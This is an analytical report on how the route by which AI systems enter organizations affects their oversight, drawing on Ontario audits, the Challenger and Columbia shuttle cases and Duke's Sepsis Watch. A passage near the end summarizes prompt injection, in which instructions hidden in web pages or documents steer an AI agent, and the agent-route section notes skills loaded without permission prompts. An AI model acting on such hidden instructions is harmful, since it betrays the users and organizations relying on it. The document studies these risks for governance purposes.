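# How the Route by Which AI Enters an Organization Affects Whether It Is Overseen

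## The claim and the routes by which AI enters an organization

Organizations come to use AI systems in many ways. A government department holds a tender, a manager puts a subscription on a purchasing card, a supplier switches on a new function in software the office already has, or an employee opens a free account. The way a system comes into use is its *entry route*, which some authors call a "deployment pathway". Different routes give different people a chance to review the system, and some give nobody that chance. One claim about AI governance is that the entry route has more influence than written policy, resources or the stakes of the task on whether anyone checks a system before people rely on it and monitors it afterwards.

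AI meeting transcribers enter organizations by several of these routes. A transcriber records a conversation, turns the speech into text and writes a summary. In medicine the tool is usually called an "AI scribe", and doctors use the summary as a draft of their notes. A clinic in Ontario, Canada, can choose one from a list of vendors that Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, drew up through competitive bidding. The arrangement, *Tender-20123*, has been in force since April 2025 and is open to bodies inside and outside the provincial government. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the agency evaluated bidders. The agency gave them all the same two simulated recordings of a clinician with a patient, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes for errors. It also asked for a threat risk assessment,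 which covers security weaknesses, and a privacy impact assessment, which covers what could go wrong with personal information and how likely that is.

In September 2024, a commercial AI transcriber that an Ontario hospital had not approved joined the hospital's online liver rounds and recorded a discussion of seven patients. A physician who had left the hospital in June 2023 had installed the tool, Otter.ai, on a personal device. The software found the meeting invitation in his private calendar, where it remained because he had used a personal email address for the meeting group and the organizer had never removed him. According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), the recording came to light only when participants received an automatic email with the summary and access to the transcript.

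Those are different products in different settings, so the pair illustrates the claim but does not test it. The University of British Columbia (UBC) offers a closer comparison. UBC's *PIA Guidelines* (2025) allow staff to use Zoom's AI Companion without a new privacy assessment if they use the university's enterprise licence, leave voice identification off and collect no personal information from outsiders. The exemption does not apply to free or personal accounts. An employee could use the same software in the same meeting from either kind of account, but the university's review would cover only the enterprise account.

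### What counts as oversight

Oversight consists of evaluating an AI system before use and monitoring it during use, and someone with the authority to change or stop the system must be responsible for both.

Evaluation means checking whether a system is ready to be used. In *local evaluation*, a more demanding form, the organization tests the system on its own data or work instead of relying on the vendor's results. When Ontario's government bought a facial recognition service to verify people's identity, the vendor supplied the test reports. One report covered 214 people, a group it described as too small. The Auditor General found that the ministry had not challenged these limits and had no plan for more representative testing or for monitoring bias after launch. The ministry has since said that it rolled the service out in phases with more diverse testers.

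Monitoring checks whether the system is still fit for use. An evaluation becomes outdated because vendors update their models and a model's reliability can fall as conditions change. An organization can have either evaluation or monitoring without the other. In Ontario, the official process for a government AI project ends with a tracking step after approval, but the ministry had set no roles, guidelines or timelines for that step. Meanwhile, its security software logged staff visits to unapproved AI websites, though it had no controls to monitor what staff uploaded there.

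Authority is easy to overlook. After the liver rounds, the hospital knew about the transcriber and could keep it out of further meetings. But the account belonged to the former physician, so the hospital asked him to write to Otter.ai to have the recording deleted, and he never replied. The commissioner's office told the hospital to send the company its own deletion request.

### The eight routes

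A *checkpoint* is a point where someone must see or approve a system before it can go further, such as a purchase review or the granting of access to data. A *competitive purchase* usually goes through the most checkpoints. The buyer publishes its needs, vendors bid, and procurement staff, lawyers and IT specialists look at the system before anyone signs a contract. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes this process based on what employees of seven US cities reported.

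A *purchase under a cost threshold* can skip nearly all of this. Each organization sets a price below which staff may buy without a tender or central review, often with a purchasing card, and the buyer may be the only person who knows about the purchase. Price is sometimes a poor measure of risk. *AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) describes a city that launched a parking study in a neighbourhood with a history of over-policing. The study covered only one square, so it fell under the threshold and did not go through the full process.

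A *free trial, pilot or gift* often involves no payment for finance or procurement staff to approve, so the team that accepts the system is often the only one that sees it. Gifts can be large. Palantir, a data-analysis company, donated its predictive policing technology to New Orleans.

An organization that *joins another body's contract* gets a system that somebody reviewed for another buyer. An Ontario clinic that picks from Supply Ontario's list, for example, depends on Supply Ontario's reading of the bids. The existing terms can also limit what the newcomer can require of the vendor. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a disaster-planning tool at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Officials used an existing contract because a new one would have missed their deadlines,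 then found they could not require the vendor to do testing after the award.

An *embedded feature* is an AI function that a vendor adds or switches on in software the organization already uses. Reviewers may have examined the software years earlier, and the person who now sees the new function, if anyone does, is the program's administrator. A feature can also come with an ordinary purchase. GAO describes how the General Services Administration, a central buyer for the US government, acquired maintenance-tracking software that included a chatbot the agency had never listed as a requirement. Even where the law anticipates updates, it does not require a new review for every one. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that for AI the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, an update requires a new conformity assessment (the formal check against the Act's requirements) if the original assessment did not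 plan for the update and it affects compliance.

*In-house development* involves no vendor and therefore no purchase review. The builders and whoever grants them access to data can see the system, but outsiders see very little. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that governments and the public cannot reliably determine which systems AI developers run inside their own companies, or how they use them. A developer's use of its own models, called *internal deployment*, often happens before or without any release and produces none of the signals that a public launch does.

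*An employee's own tool* may be known only to that employee. Generative AI needs no new equipment, as *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) points out, so workers can start using it without their employer's support. In *AI-driven Software Development*, Mandl and Mandl (2026) trace a path for software companies that starts with informal use. Use without the organization's approval is called *shadow AI*, and it can far exceed approved use. Between April and August 2025, 94% of the Ontario public service's use of popular generative AI websites was on sites other than the one approved chatbot. The figure measures usage, not the number of staff, and it comes from network logs, which would miss use on a phone with a private connection.

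The newest route is *a tool installed by an AI agent*. An agent is software in which an AI model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as running commands or sending messages. Agents extend themselves with "skills", which are files of instructions for a particular kind of task, and with outside servers that offer more tools. *SkillGate* (2026) describes skills that reach a coding agent from public registries, or from such a server while the agent is working. The user sees the addition if the agent shows a *permission prompt*, a request for approval before it acts, but settings can grant permission in advance. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) found that, among setups configured to use such servers, 24.5% of the declarations did not fix a version, so what the agent loads may change after someone has reviewed it.

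These routes can overlap. The hospital's transcriber came from an individual's own account, but once it had access to his calendar, it could join meetings and share notes without his direct intervention. The legal commentator Scassa therefore treats it as an agent in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*. The routes also don't have fixed checkpoints. One of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied put donated software through the same central review as purchases.

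### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak claim, that the route determines which checks a system triggers, is hard to doubt. A purchase review applies only to purchases, and under UBC's guidance the rule for a tool depends partly on which account staff use to access it. Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI* (2025) draws on conversations with more than fifty practitioners and experts. It reports that AI often arrives through free pilots, grants, built-in features and academic partnerships, with less opportunity for oversight.

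The strong claim is that the route by which AI enters an organization matters more than anything else the organization might blame for missing oversight. For this claim to hold, the route must account for missing oversight better than four rival explanations do.

One is resources, since evaluation takes people who know how to do it, and officials at all five agencies in GAO's review said they had too little access to such experts. Staff on one project at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled even to write criteria for choosing between vendors. If this is the main obstacle, an organization short of resources will neglect a system it bought through a tender about as badly as one it got for free.

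Another possible explanation is that organizations look harder at dangerous systems, and that cheap tools get little attention because most of them deserve little. This is a problem for the strong claim because cost thresholds exist to sort purchases by risk. If card purchases get less scrutiny than tenders, the reason could be what people buy with cards. The parking study shows that this sorting sometimes fails, but not how often.

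Most organizations act on a rival explanation, that oversight depends on written policy. The Open Contracting Partnership cites polling in which over 60% of public servants had experimented with AI but only 35% had received any guidance, which makes more guidance seem the obvious remedy. However, the 94% figure dates from after Ontario adopted a directive requiring a risk assessment for every AI system in its public service. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) suggests that policy can fall short because a framework depends on authority it does not create. Its evidence is a simulation in which language models played four roles at a consumer lender, so it offers a plausible mechanism but no observations of a real company.

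Finally, vendor secrecy can leave a buyer unable to examine what it bought, even if it followed every purchasing step. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used 168,550 student records from an Ontario college to simulate the limits that vendors' contracts typically set on systems for predicting which students will drop out. Under these limits, the college could adjust the scores but not the model. Six methods of correcting unfair scores moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently reducing the disparities. The study covers one college under simulated limits, but it suggests that a formal purchase does not guarantee control of the system.

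The cleanest way to separate the effect of the route from other explanations would be to compare the same tool, doing the same work in the same organization, when it enters by two different routes. The strong claim predicts a large difference in oversight. Explanations based on resources, stakes, policy or vendor secrecy predict little or no difference, because those factors would be the same in both cases.

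### Three chances multiplied

A simple chain shows where each explanation does its work:

*chance of lasting oversight = chance a reviewer sees the system × chance the reviewer evaluates it once seen × chance monitoring persists*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers see 95% of the systems that arrive by tender and 20% of those bought on a purchasing card. On both routes, they evaluate 60% of the systems they see, and monitoring lasts for 70% of those they evaluate. The share of all systems that get lasting monitoring is then 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.40 for tenders and 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.08 for card purchases. This roughly fivefold gap comes entirely from the difference in the share of systems that reviewers see.

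More resources mainly improve evaluation. If the organization hired enough experts to evaluate everything its reviewers saw, the chance of oversight for a card purchase would rise only to 0.14. Adding perfect monitoring would raise it to 0.20 at most, because nobody can evaluate a system they do not know about. This limit is the best argument for the strong claim, but the claim holds only if few systems on the quiet routes are seen and evaluation on the formal routes is reasonably good. If the chance of evaluation after a tender fell from 0.6 to 0.1, the chance of oversight for a tender would be 0.07, slightly lower than for a card purchase.

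Ontario's tender for AI transcribers suggests that this is a real possibility. Reviewers saw every system, but accuracy counted for 4% of the score, against 30% for a vendor's presence in the province. No criterion had a minimum mark, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still qualify. In the tests, 12 of the 20 successful systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine fabricated information. Supply Ontario approved five of the vendors even though they never submitted the threat and privacy assessments.

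Monitoring fails more slowly, through *procedural drift*, in which daily practice gradually departs from written procedure without anyone deciding to change the procedure. Under the guidelines, Ontario's doctors were supposed to check the transcribers' notes by hand, but the software didn't require them to confirm that they had, so they could gradually stop checking without any record of the change.

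The division between these factors is rough. FEMA's borrowed contract limited testing as well as review, so a route can also affect later stages of oversight. Vendor secrecy mainly affects evaluation. High stakes may prompt staff to report a system as well as reviewers to study it. Policy makes a system more likely to be noticed when it creates a checkpoint that people cannot easily bypass.

### What each kind of evidence could show

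No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Organizational theory can explain why monitoring lapses, but not how often. Fieldwork records what people do, including with unregistered tools, but only in the few workplaces that admit researchers. Interviews with buyers can show which steps were skipped in a purchase and why, but buyers can only describe the systems that reached them. In some of the cities Johnson and colleagues studied, the staff responsible for AI governance lacked basic knowledge of what their colleagues were using.

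Surveys can measure how common a practice is and, with enough organizations, compare the effect of resources with that of the route. Much depends on who answers, though. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* notes that surveys of workers find more use of generative AI than surveys of firms do, which suggests that workers start before their employers have a formal plan. Official inventories also miss use that the employer doesn't know about. US federal agencies compile their own, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* adds that some offices are unsure what to report.

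Documented cases show in detail how oversight went missing, but only where somebody noticed. The hospital might never have known about the transcriber if it had not emailed its summary. For AI agents, usage data can record what users allow, and experiments can change one condition while holding the rest fixed. Such experiments come closest to isolating a cause, but their conditions differ from those of a real office. On internal deployment, outsiders depend largely on what AI developers choose to publish about themselves. Legal texts establish which routes a duty covers, but not whether anyone carries it out.

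## Theory: why daily practice departs from written procedure

Two bodies of research help explain how an organization can have rules for checking a technology and still fail to check it. Accident researchers have described how working checks weaken over months or years, which they call drift. Researchers who study workplace technology have described how staff take up tools that never went through a check. The best-documented case concerns rubber seals on a rocket, and nearly all of the research predates modern AI.

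### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked from a booster rocket through a joint that two rubber rings, called O-rings, were meant to seal. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had seen O-ring damage for years and kept flying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about a decade working out why. She attributed it to the *normalization of deviance*, in which people gradually come to treat as normal something that their own earlier standards would have counted as a fault.

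Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the O-rings in the shuttle's booster joints, so the original standard was no damage. In a 1977 test, a joint opened under pressure though it was designed to close, and the NASA engineer Leon Ray wrote that making no change would be unacceptable. NASA then used larger rings and thicker shims, and in 1980 a review committee judged the boosters fit to fly. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.053 inches. The shuttle landed safely, and nobody raised the damage at the top-level review before the next launch.

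After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more rings, Thiokol's engineers calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. On the basis of these results, NASA approved the next flight, accepting that some erosion might occur, so the standard now allowed any damage up to 0.090 inches.

Part of the damage came from a safety check. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the joints to confirm that the rings sealed, and the air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from gas. The main joints had shown one case of damage in the first nine flights. After NASA raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of missions had damage. NASA and Thiokol both knew of the link but kept the higher pressure, because at lower pressure the putty could hide a ring that didn't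 seal.

In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch so far, and hot gas got past a primary ring and heated the backup behind it. Thiokol told NASA that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". A flight that April exceeded the erosion limit of 0.090 inches, which had assumed that the primary ring worked. When engineers took apart one of the flight's nozzle joints, they found that the primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, imposed a "launch constraint", an official status that required a review of the problem before each flight. He then waived it for every later flight, including *Challenger*'s, when the joints were at 31°F. In Thiokol's bench tests, a compressed ring at 50°F had not sprung back after ten minutes.

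Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes a five-step sequence that repeated from launch to launch. Engineers found a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. If it returned safely, the damage they had accepted became the baseline for the next review. A simplified formula shows why such a standard moves in only one direction. Let *L* be the largest damage that reviewers accept and *d* the damage they find after a safe flight. If they treat every safe return as proof that the damage was tolerable, then

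*new L = the larger of old L and d*

and *L* can rise but never fall. Safe returns deserved much less weight than that. The shuttle had flown 24 times before *Challenger* without a disaster. If every flight had carried the same independent risk, even a risk of about 12% would have produced such a run one time in twenty.

Vaughan gives three reasons why the standard kept moving and nobody intervened. The first is the force of precedent, which she calls the production of culture. The second is that NASA worked under tight budgets and launch schedules, and its engineers had learned to treat trade-offs between cost, schedule and safety as routine. The third is that the people responsible for oversight depended on summaries. At the lowest level of NASA's four-tier review, engineers argued for whole days over thick packs of charts, but the top level spent ten minutes on two pages. Vaughan calls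 this *structural secrecy*, because overseers could lose sight of how serious the damage was without anyone hiding it.

She initially expected to find misconduct, but gave up that hypothesis after examining three of the most controversial "rule violations" and finding that each had complied with NASA's rules. A waiver, for instance, was a signed document that recorded an exception after an extra review. Her theory therefore differs from its popular version, in which people break safety rules and get away with it. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, for example, describes the deviations as departures from safety protocols. NASA's paperwork was largely in order, so an auditor who looked only for missing signatures could have missed the problem.

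Vaughan had unusually good evidence, including some 9,000 pages of interview transcripts, but parts of her reading are open to dispute. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo of a "catastrophe". Vaughan argues that the word was an official category that NASA applied to hundreds of parts, and that colleagues read it without alarm. But in the same memo Boisjoly wrote of his "honest and very real fear", which is hard to read as bureaucratic language. The organization had normalized the damage by then, though some people in it still saw it as dangerous.

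### Local habits and the Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots were operating under the control of an American radar aircraft and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters (New World Encyclopedia, *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*). Scott Snook, an army officer, wrote a book about the shootdown, *Friendly Fire* (2000), and coined the term *practical drift* for "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

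In his model, planners first write rules for the most demanding situation, in which many units depend closely on each other. Once operations begin, the units mostly work apart, and the rules seem excessive for their daily work. Each unit develops shortcuts that save time and cause no trouble, and newcomers learn them as the normal way to work. Then a situation arises in which the units do depend on each other, and each acts on the belief that the others still follow the original rules. This can end in disaster even if every unit acts reasonably from its own point of view.

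"Drift" doesn't describe some of the facts well. According to another encyclopedia article of the same title, *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, the operation's staff didn't consider the Army helicopter unit part of the operation. The officer who directed that staff knew about this flight because a commander had telephoned him the night before, but neither he nor his predecessors had set up any way to tell the air component about Black Hawk flights. There was therefore no written procedure for practice to drift from. Leveson, Allen and Storey attribute the shootdown to inadequate control over safety at each level of the organization, an explanation that covers missing procedures as well as lapsed ones. The distinction affects the remedy, because reminding people of a rule helps only if the rule exists.

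### Rasmussen's boundary model

Vaughan and Snook each built a theory from a single disaster. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen wanted a model that would apply to hazardous work in general. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. The boundaries are economic failure, a workload people will not accept, and the limit of safe performance.

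Instructions never cover every detail, so people constantly try small variations in how they do a job, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Two pressures give these variations a direction. Managers push for efficiency to avoid economic failure, and staff avoid overload by finding methods that take less effort. Both pressures tend to move the work toward the limit of safety, and if people cross it and can't recover, an accident follows.

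Backup protections make the limit harder to see. When several safeguards protect against the same failure, one can lapse with no visible effect, and the safety of one person's shortcut depends on what others are doing. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and schedule had each saved time or money in ways that looked reasonable to them. The same could happen in a clinic with an AI transcriber. If a doctor stops reading the draft notes but the pharmacist still catches the wrong drug names, the doctor gets no sign that stopping was risky.

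Rasmussen therefore doubts the usual remedies. When an organization widens its safety margin, people tend to use it up. Safety campaigns counter the pressure for efficiency only while they last. He prefers to show people where the boundary lies and let them practise working near it. That requires measurement, and Rasmussen remarks that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. For AI, this means someone has to keep counting the system's mistakes after the launch.

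### How tools settle in without a decision

Much of the research on informal adoption starts from the observation that buying a technology doesn't determine how people will use it. The sociologist Stephen Barley watched two Massachusetts hospitals begin to use the same kind of CT scanner (*Technology as an Occasion for Structuring*, 1986). At one hospital, the technologists knew the machine better than most of the radiologists above them. The radiologists found this uncomfortable and increasingly let the technologists work without them. At the other, the radiologists had more experience and kept closer control of the scanning. Barley concluded that a new machine lets people renegotiate who decides what, and that the outcome depends on who knows more and how they treat each other.

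Both hospital departments had openly acquired the same type of CT scanner, but they differed in who could question the operator. This counts against the idea that the entry route determines who oversees a technology, at least once everyone knows it is there.

Wanda Orlikowski's *Using Technology and Constituting Structures* (2000) distinguishes a product and its features from the "technology-in-practice", the pattern that people create through repeated use. In one of its cases, a large consulting firm adopted Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and messages. The firm's technical staff used it to work together, but many consultants, whose careers depended on individual performance and billable hours, barely used it or used it for their own tasks. A purchase review can examine the product but not the practice, which doesn't exist yet. Collaborating with AI widens the gap between the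 two. A later article, *"Collaborating" with AI*, proposes treating AI as a counterpart within a system of work that includes its design, implementation and use, and recommends studying it through close observation of workplaces.

AI can also enter an organization without a purchase. *Shadow IT* is technology that employees use without the IT department's approval, and shadow AI is its newest form. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) summarizes more than a decade of research on shadow IT. Business units want tools sooner than the central department can supply them, cloud services make the tools easy to get, and employees who adopt them rarely mean any harm. A *workaround* has similar causes on a smaller scale. Staff keep using the approved system but avoid the step that gets in their way.

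Canale and Soulis cite a systematic review of 107 studies which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate shadow IT. One reason is that inventories list what somebody bought or installed, so a web account or a short script may not appear. Another is that users have a motive to keep quiet about these tools, and many admit in surveys that they do. In a study of 27 shadow systems, organizations phased out or replaced some after finding them and kept others under the management of either the IT department or the business unit. Discovery therefore often leads to some form of supervision, but the study can't show what happens to undiscovered systems.

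Canale and Soulis argue that AI agents will speed this up, because an agent can create unapproved scripts and automations, some of which can create more. In their model, the total grows exponentially once such tools multiply faster than the organization retires them. For example, if existing tools create 10% more each month and staff retire 5%, the number doubles in a little over a year. These rates are invented, and Canale and Soulis present their model as an argument without measurements.

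### Why a check never starts and why it stops

Checks may never start when a tool is adopted informally, or they may lapse through drift. The two processes can also reinforce each other. The pressure to save effort that erodes an approved procedure also makes an unapproved tool attractive. And when an organization discovers that staff have used a tool for a year without a known incident, reviewers may count that year in the tool's favour, much as safe landings were counted in favour of the O-rings.

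The two theories have different implications for the claim that the entry route decides whether oversight happens. Research on shadow IT supports it, since a reviewer can't evaluate a tool that nobody has reported. Drift research, however, shows how much can go wrong after a system enters by the most formal route available. Thiokol won the booster contract in a competition among four companies. NASA's evaluators ranked it last on design, development and verification, and officials chose it mainly because it was the cheapest. Erosion then came up repeatedly in reviews. Reviewers saw the system and had the authority to halt it. Monitoring continued to the end, in the sense that people kept measuring the damage, but they were not willing to act on the measurements.

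### The hindsight objection

Anyone who studies a disaster knows how it ended, so almost any earlier compromise looks like a step toward it. Vaughan criticizes the Presidential Commission for this kind of hindsight. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference on the eve of the launch, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed launching. The same criticism applies to Vaughan, who studied the O-rings only after they had failed. By her own account, NASA's charts used the words "acceptable risk" for components throughout the shuttle, and more than 700 parts were in the same failure-severity category as the boosters. Nearly all of those accepted risks caused no disaster. A pattern that precedes both safe and fatal flights is a poor predictor of which will be fatal.

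Vaughan's reply is partly about method. She reconstructed the decisions in order, from documents written before anyone knew the outcome, and asked how each decision had looked at the time. Her defenders can also point to a second case, the shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that foam from one part of the fuel tank had come off on about 10% of the flights with usable images, and that managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. After a large strike in October 2002, they gave the problem a lower status than earlier strikes had received and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after *Columbia*'s flight. The board compared the engineers' experience base to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold ever larger deviations.

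The resemblance is striking, but it is not independent confirmation, because Vaughan worked on the board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report. Hindsight is a further problem. Vaughan concedes in a later essay, *System Effects*, that once another accident happens, people overlook the ones that NASA's reforms after *Challenger* may have prevented.

A different objection, which Rasmussen accepts, is that departing from procedure often makes work safer. Instructions can't anticipate every situation, and even in nuclear power plants, where procedures are strict, researchers have repeatedly found operators modifying them for sensible reasons. Civil servants who want to disrupt an office follow every rule to the letter. Vaughan criticizes *Columbia*'s mission managers for sticking to an unsuitable protocol after the foam strike, when they needed to improvise. A nurse who departs from procedure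 by overriding a badly tuned AI alert may likewise help the patient.

Drift theorists therefore need a way to tell harmful from useful adaptation before anything goes wrong, and the *Columbia* board's findings suggest one. The board concluded that engineers understood what was happening with both the foam and the O-rings, but never why. They relaxed the standard because nothing bad had followed, without learning what made the damage harmless or when it would stop being so. Someone could have checked in 1984 whether engineers knew these things. This test also helps explain why NASA grounded the shuttle for other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, whose danger was plain.

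Rasmussen argues that many deviations seem harmless because backup protections conceal the harm. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove. An accident would confirm it, and a long run without accidents would only mean that the protections were still holding. To be testable, a theory of drift has to predict something other than accidents, such as looser standards and less checking.

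Boisjoly objected on other grounds, telling Vaughan after he read her manuscript, "You make us sound like puppets." He had argued against the launch, and an explanation that attributes the decision to culture and structure leaves little room for his dissent. The *Columbia* board insisted that individuals remain accountable even when the system shapes their choices. Mulloy could have declined to sign the waivers. The theory explains why signing seemed reasonable without implying that he had no choice.

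### Rehberger's application to AI products

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* uses the term for a gradual over-reliance on the output of large language models, especially in agents. Such models don't follow instructions consistently, and an attacker can exploit this through *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Rehberger argues that companies nevertheless let model output trigger consequential actions. Because nothing bad happens most of the time, they relax or drop human review, and they mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who quotes the essay at length, wondered in a post with the same title whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused economic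 harm large enough to make headlines.

Rehberger attacks the reasoning that a thing is safe because it worked last time, which is the same reasoning that moved the O-ring limit. Some differences between AI products and the shuttle make matters worse. NASA recovered its boosters from the sea, took them apart and measured the erosion in thousandths of an inch. Most offices don't examine an AI system's output that closely after using it, so they may have no record of anomalies to normalize. A team that quietly stops reading AI summaries is closer to Snook's practical drift than to what Vaughan found at NASA, where accepting damage left a long trail of signed documents.

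Attackers also differ from O-rings because they search for the weakest point and can wait until a product has access to something valuable. Years without an attack may show only that nobody had yet found one worthwhile. For ordinary mistakes, however, experience with AI can be much better evidence than 24 shuttle flights provided. A company that has processed a million invoices with AI and checked a random sample knows a good deal about its error rate, at least until the vendor changes the model.

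The weakest part of the analogy is the word "deviance", which implies that people have moved away from an earlier standard. The shuttle had such a standard, because its designers expected no erosion. Some AI products may have gone on sale with little human review from the start. That might be reckless, but it would be a decision, and Vaughan's theory is about how people come to accept a lower standard without deciding to. To establish normalization at an AI company, a researcher would need internal records showing a stricter standard and how staff relaxed it step by step.

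### What evidence about AI could contradict the theories

If Vaughan is right, organizations that log their AI systems' errors should come to tolerate more errors after periods without serious incidents, even though no new tests justify the change, and their reviewers should keep signing approvals. Her account would be less plausible if tolerances usually stayed the same, or if an unexplained error usually led someone to suspend the system.

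Snook's theory implies that the worst failures will occur between groups. A procurement office might approve a system expecting users to check its output, while the users assume that procurement tested it. If most serious failures arise within a single team that knows its own habits, practical drift explains little about AI failures.

Rasmussen's model gives the most direct prediction about individuals. People should check less when checking takes effort and rarely finds a mistake, and more when they learn about errors they missed. Records of how the same users supervise AI agents over time can test this. If people kept checking at a steady rate under a heavy workload, with no feedback on errors, that would be evidence against the model.

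Barley and Orlikowski would expect the same AI product to receive different oversight in different organizations, and even in different departments, depending on who understands it and what their work rewards. This prediction is the most serious challenge to the strong claim about entry routes. If researchers compared many workplaces and found that oversight varied with the route and hardly at all with local expertise or incentives, that would support the strong claim and count against Barley and Orlikowski.

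The research on shadow IT implies that unapproved use should fall when an organization quickly provides an adequate approved tool. Ontario's public service had an approved chatbot, yet nearly all of its chatbot traffic went to other chatbots. This counts against the theory unless the approved tool was worse or harder to get. A better test would compare usage before and after an employer offers staff the same product they already use on their own accounts. If staff kept using their own accounts, slow or inadequate supply could not be the main reason for shadow AI.

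## Fieldwork in workplaces that adopted AI

Researchers can test theories of drift by observing a workplace. This is called *ethnography* when they stay long enough to learn how people really do the work, usually by combining observation with interviews. Two teaching hospitals in the United States have let ethnographers follow AI systems closely. Studies of generative AI at work are newer and depend more on what people tell researchers.

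### Sepsis Watch, a system built in-house

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Doctors can treat it, but they struggle to recognize it early and don't agree on a definition. Duke University's health system built Sepsis Watch to help its emergency department find these patients sooner. *Repairing Innovation*, by Elish and Watkins, describes how the hospital fitted Sepsis Watch into its daily work. Duke did not fund Elish, an anthropologist, but she also wrote an article with the team that built Sepsis Watch. That article, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), draws on 27 interviews and more than thirty hours of observation during a two-and-a-half-year project.

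The model recalculates each adult patient's risk of sepsis every hour from the electronic record. If the risk passes 60%, the patient appears in red on an iPad. A nurse from the rapid response team, which normally answers emergencies around the hospital, then phones the doctor in charge, who decides whether to treat. Only about one in five red alerts was correct, so the system depended on people to identify the false ones. The designers chose a phone call because an earlier alert system had failed. It had produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and clinicians cancelled 86% of its notifications.

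Duke built Sepsis Watch itself, so there was no purchase to review, but several groups still reviewed the project. In *The algorithm journey map*, Boag, Hasan and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the sequence from 20 interviews with six members of Duke's innovation team. A group of clinicians won funding in an internal competition. An ethics board approved the use of past patient records, and later a "silent trial" in which the model ran on live data without affecting anyone's care. The hospital's regulatory staff compared the system with draft guidance from the Food and Drug Administration and concluded that it was not a medical device. Physician leaders approved it before work began on connecting it to the hospital's systems, and again before clinical use.

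The team added checks that nobody had required. It registered a clinical trial and its target outcomes in advance, set up an outside safety board, and discussed turning the system off if care didn't improve. It also wrote a one-page fact sheet, modelled on a drug label, which listed test results for the model and the circumstances in which staff should stop using the model.

Many of the other checkpoints existed because the team needed something from someone else. It needed patient data, which the ethics board controlled, and a live feed from a $700 million records system, which the IT department ran. It also needed nurses, but it had worked mostly with physician leaders and assumed that news would reach their nursing counterparts. The team did not learn that the people who would supply the staff had been left out until it met the chief nursing officer to plan the launch. The officer called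 a meeting, and nursing leaders then changed the workflow. This refines the claim about entry routes by suggesting that in-house development can involve many checkpoints if the builders depend on other departments, and perhaps none if they need only a laptop and data they already have.

Monitoring of Sepsis Watch also continued after its launch, which *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* dates to 5 November 2018. The innovation team usually handed pilot projects to operational staff after 12 months. It kept Sepsis Watch, on the principle "we built it, we own it", and put a 55-inch screen in its office showing the model's current output. A committee of nursing, medical and IT leaders met every month during the pilot, and it changed the workflow after the first month in response to the nurses' comments.

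Boag and colleagues name two owners of the system, the doctor who championed it and the project manager. Under them, staff check whether the system is running, whether the volume of data has changed and whether the model still performs well. Every six months they update the lists of drugs and equipment that the data feed recognizes. The owners have to find new funding from time to time, so even this monitoring is not guaranteed.

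The owners were not neutral either. The rapid response nurses had belonged to cardiology, which was not responsible for the quality of sepsis care, so their managers had little reason to give them time for the tool. Hospital leaders moved them to a new unit that was responsible for sepsis care quality, and the tool's clinical champion became the unit's director. This gave the nurses time for the work, but it also put a person who had proposed the system in charge of its main users, which gave the outside safety board a real role.

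Duke has since built a permanent review program. According to Duke University's own account, *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care*, a model that does well in a demonstration must still perform well on Duke's patient data and in its clinical work. As described, the rule requires local evaluation regardless of any one project team's enthusiasm.

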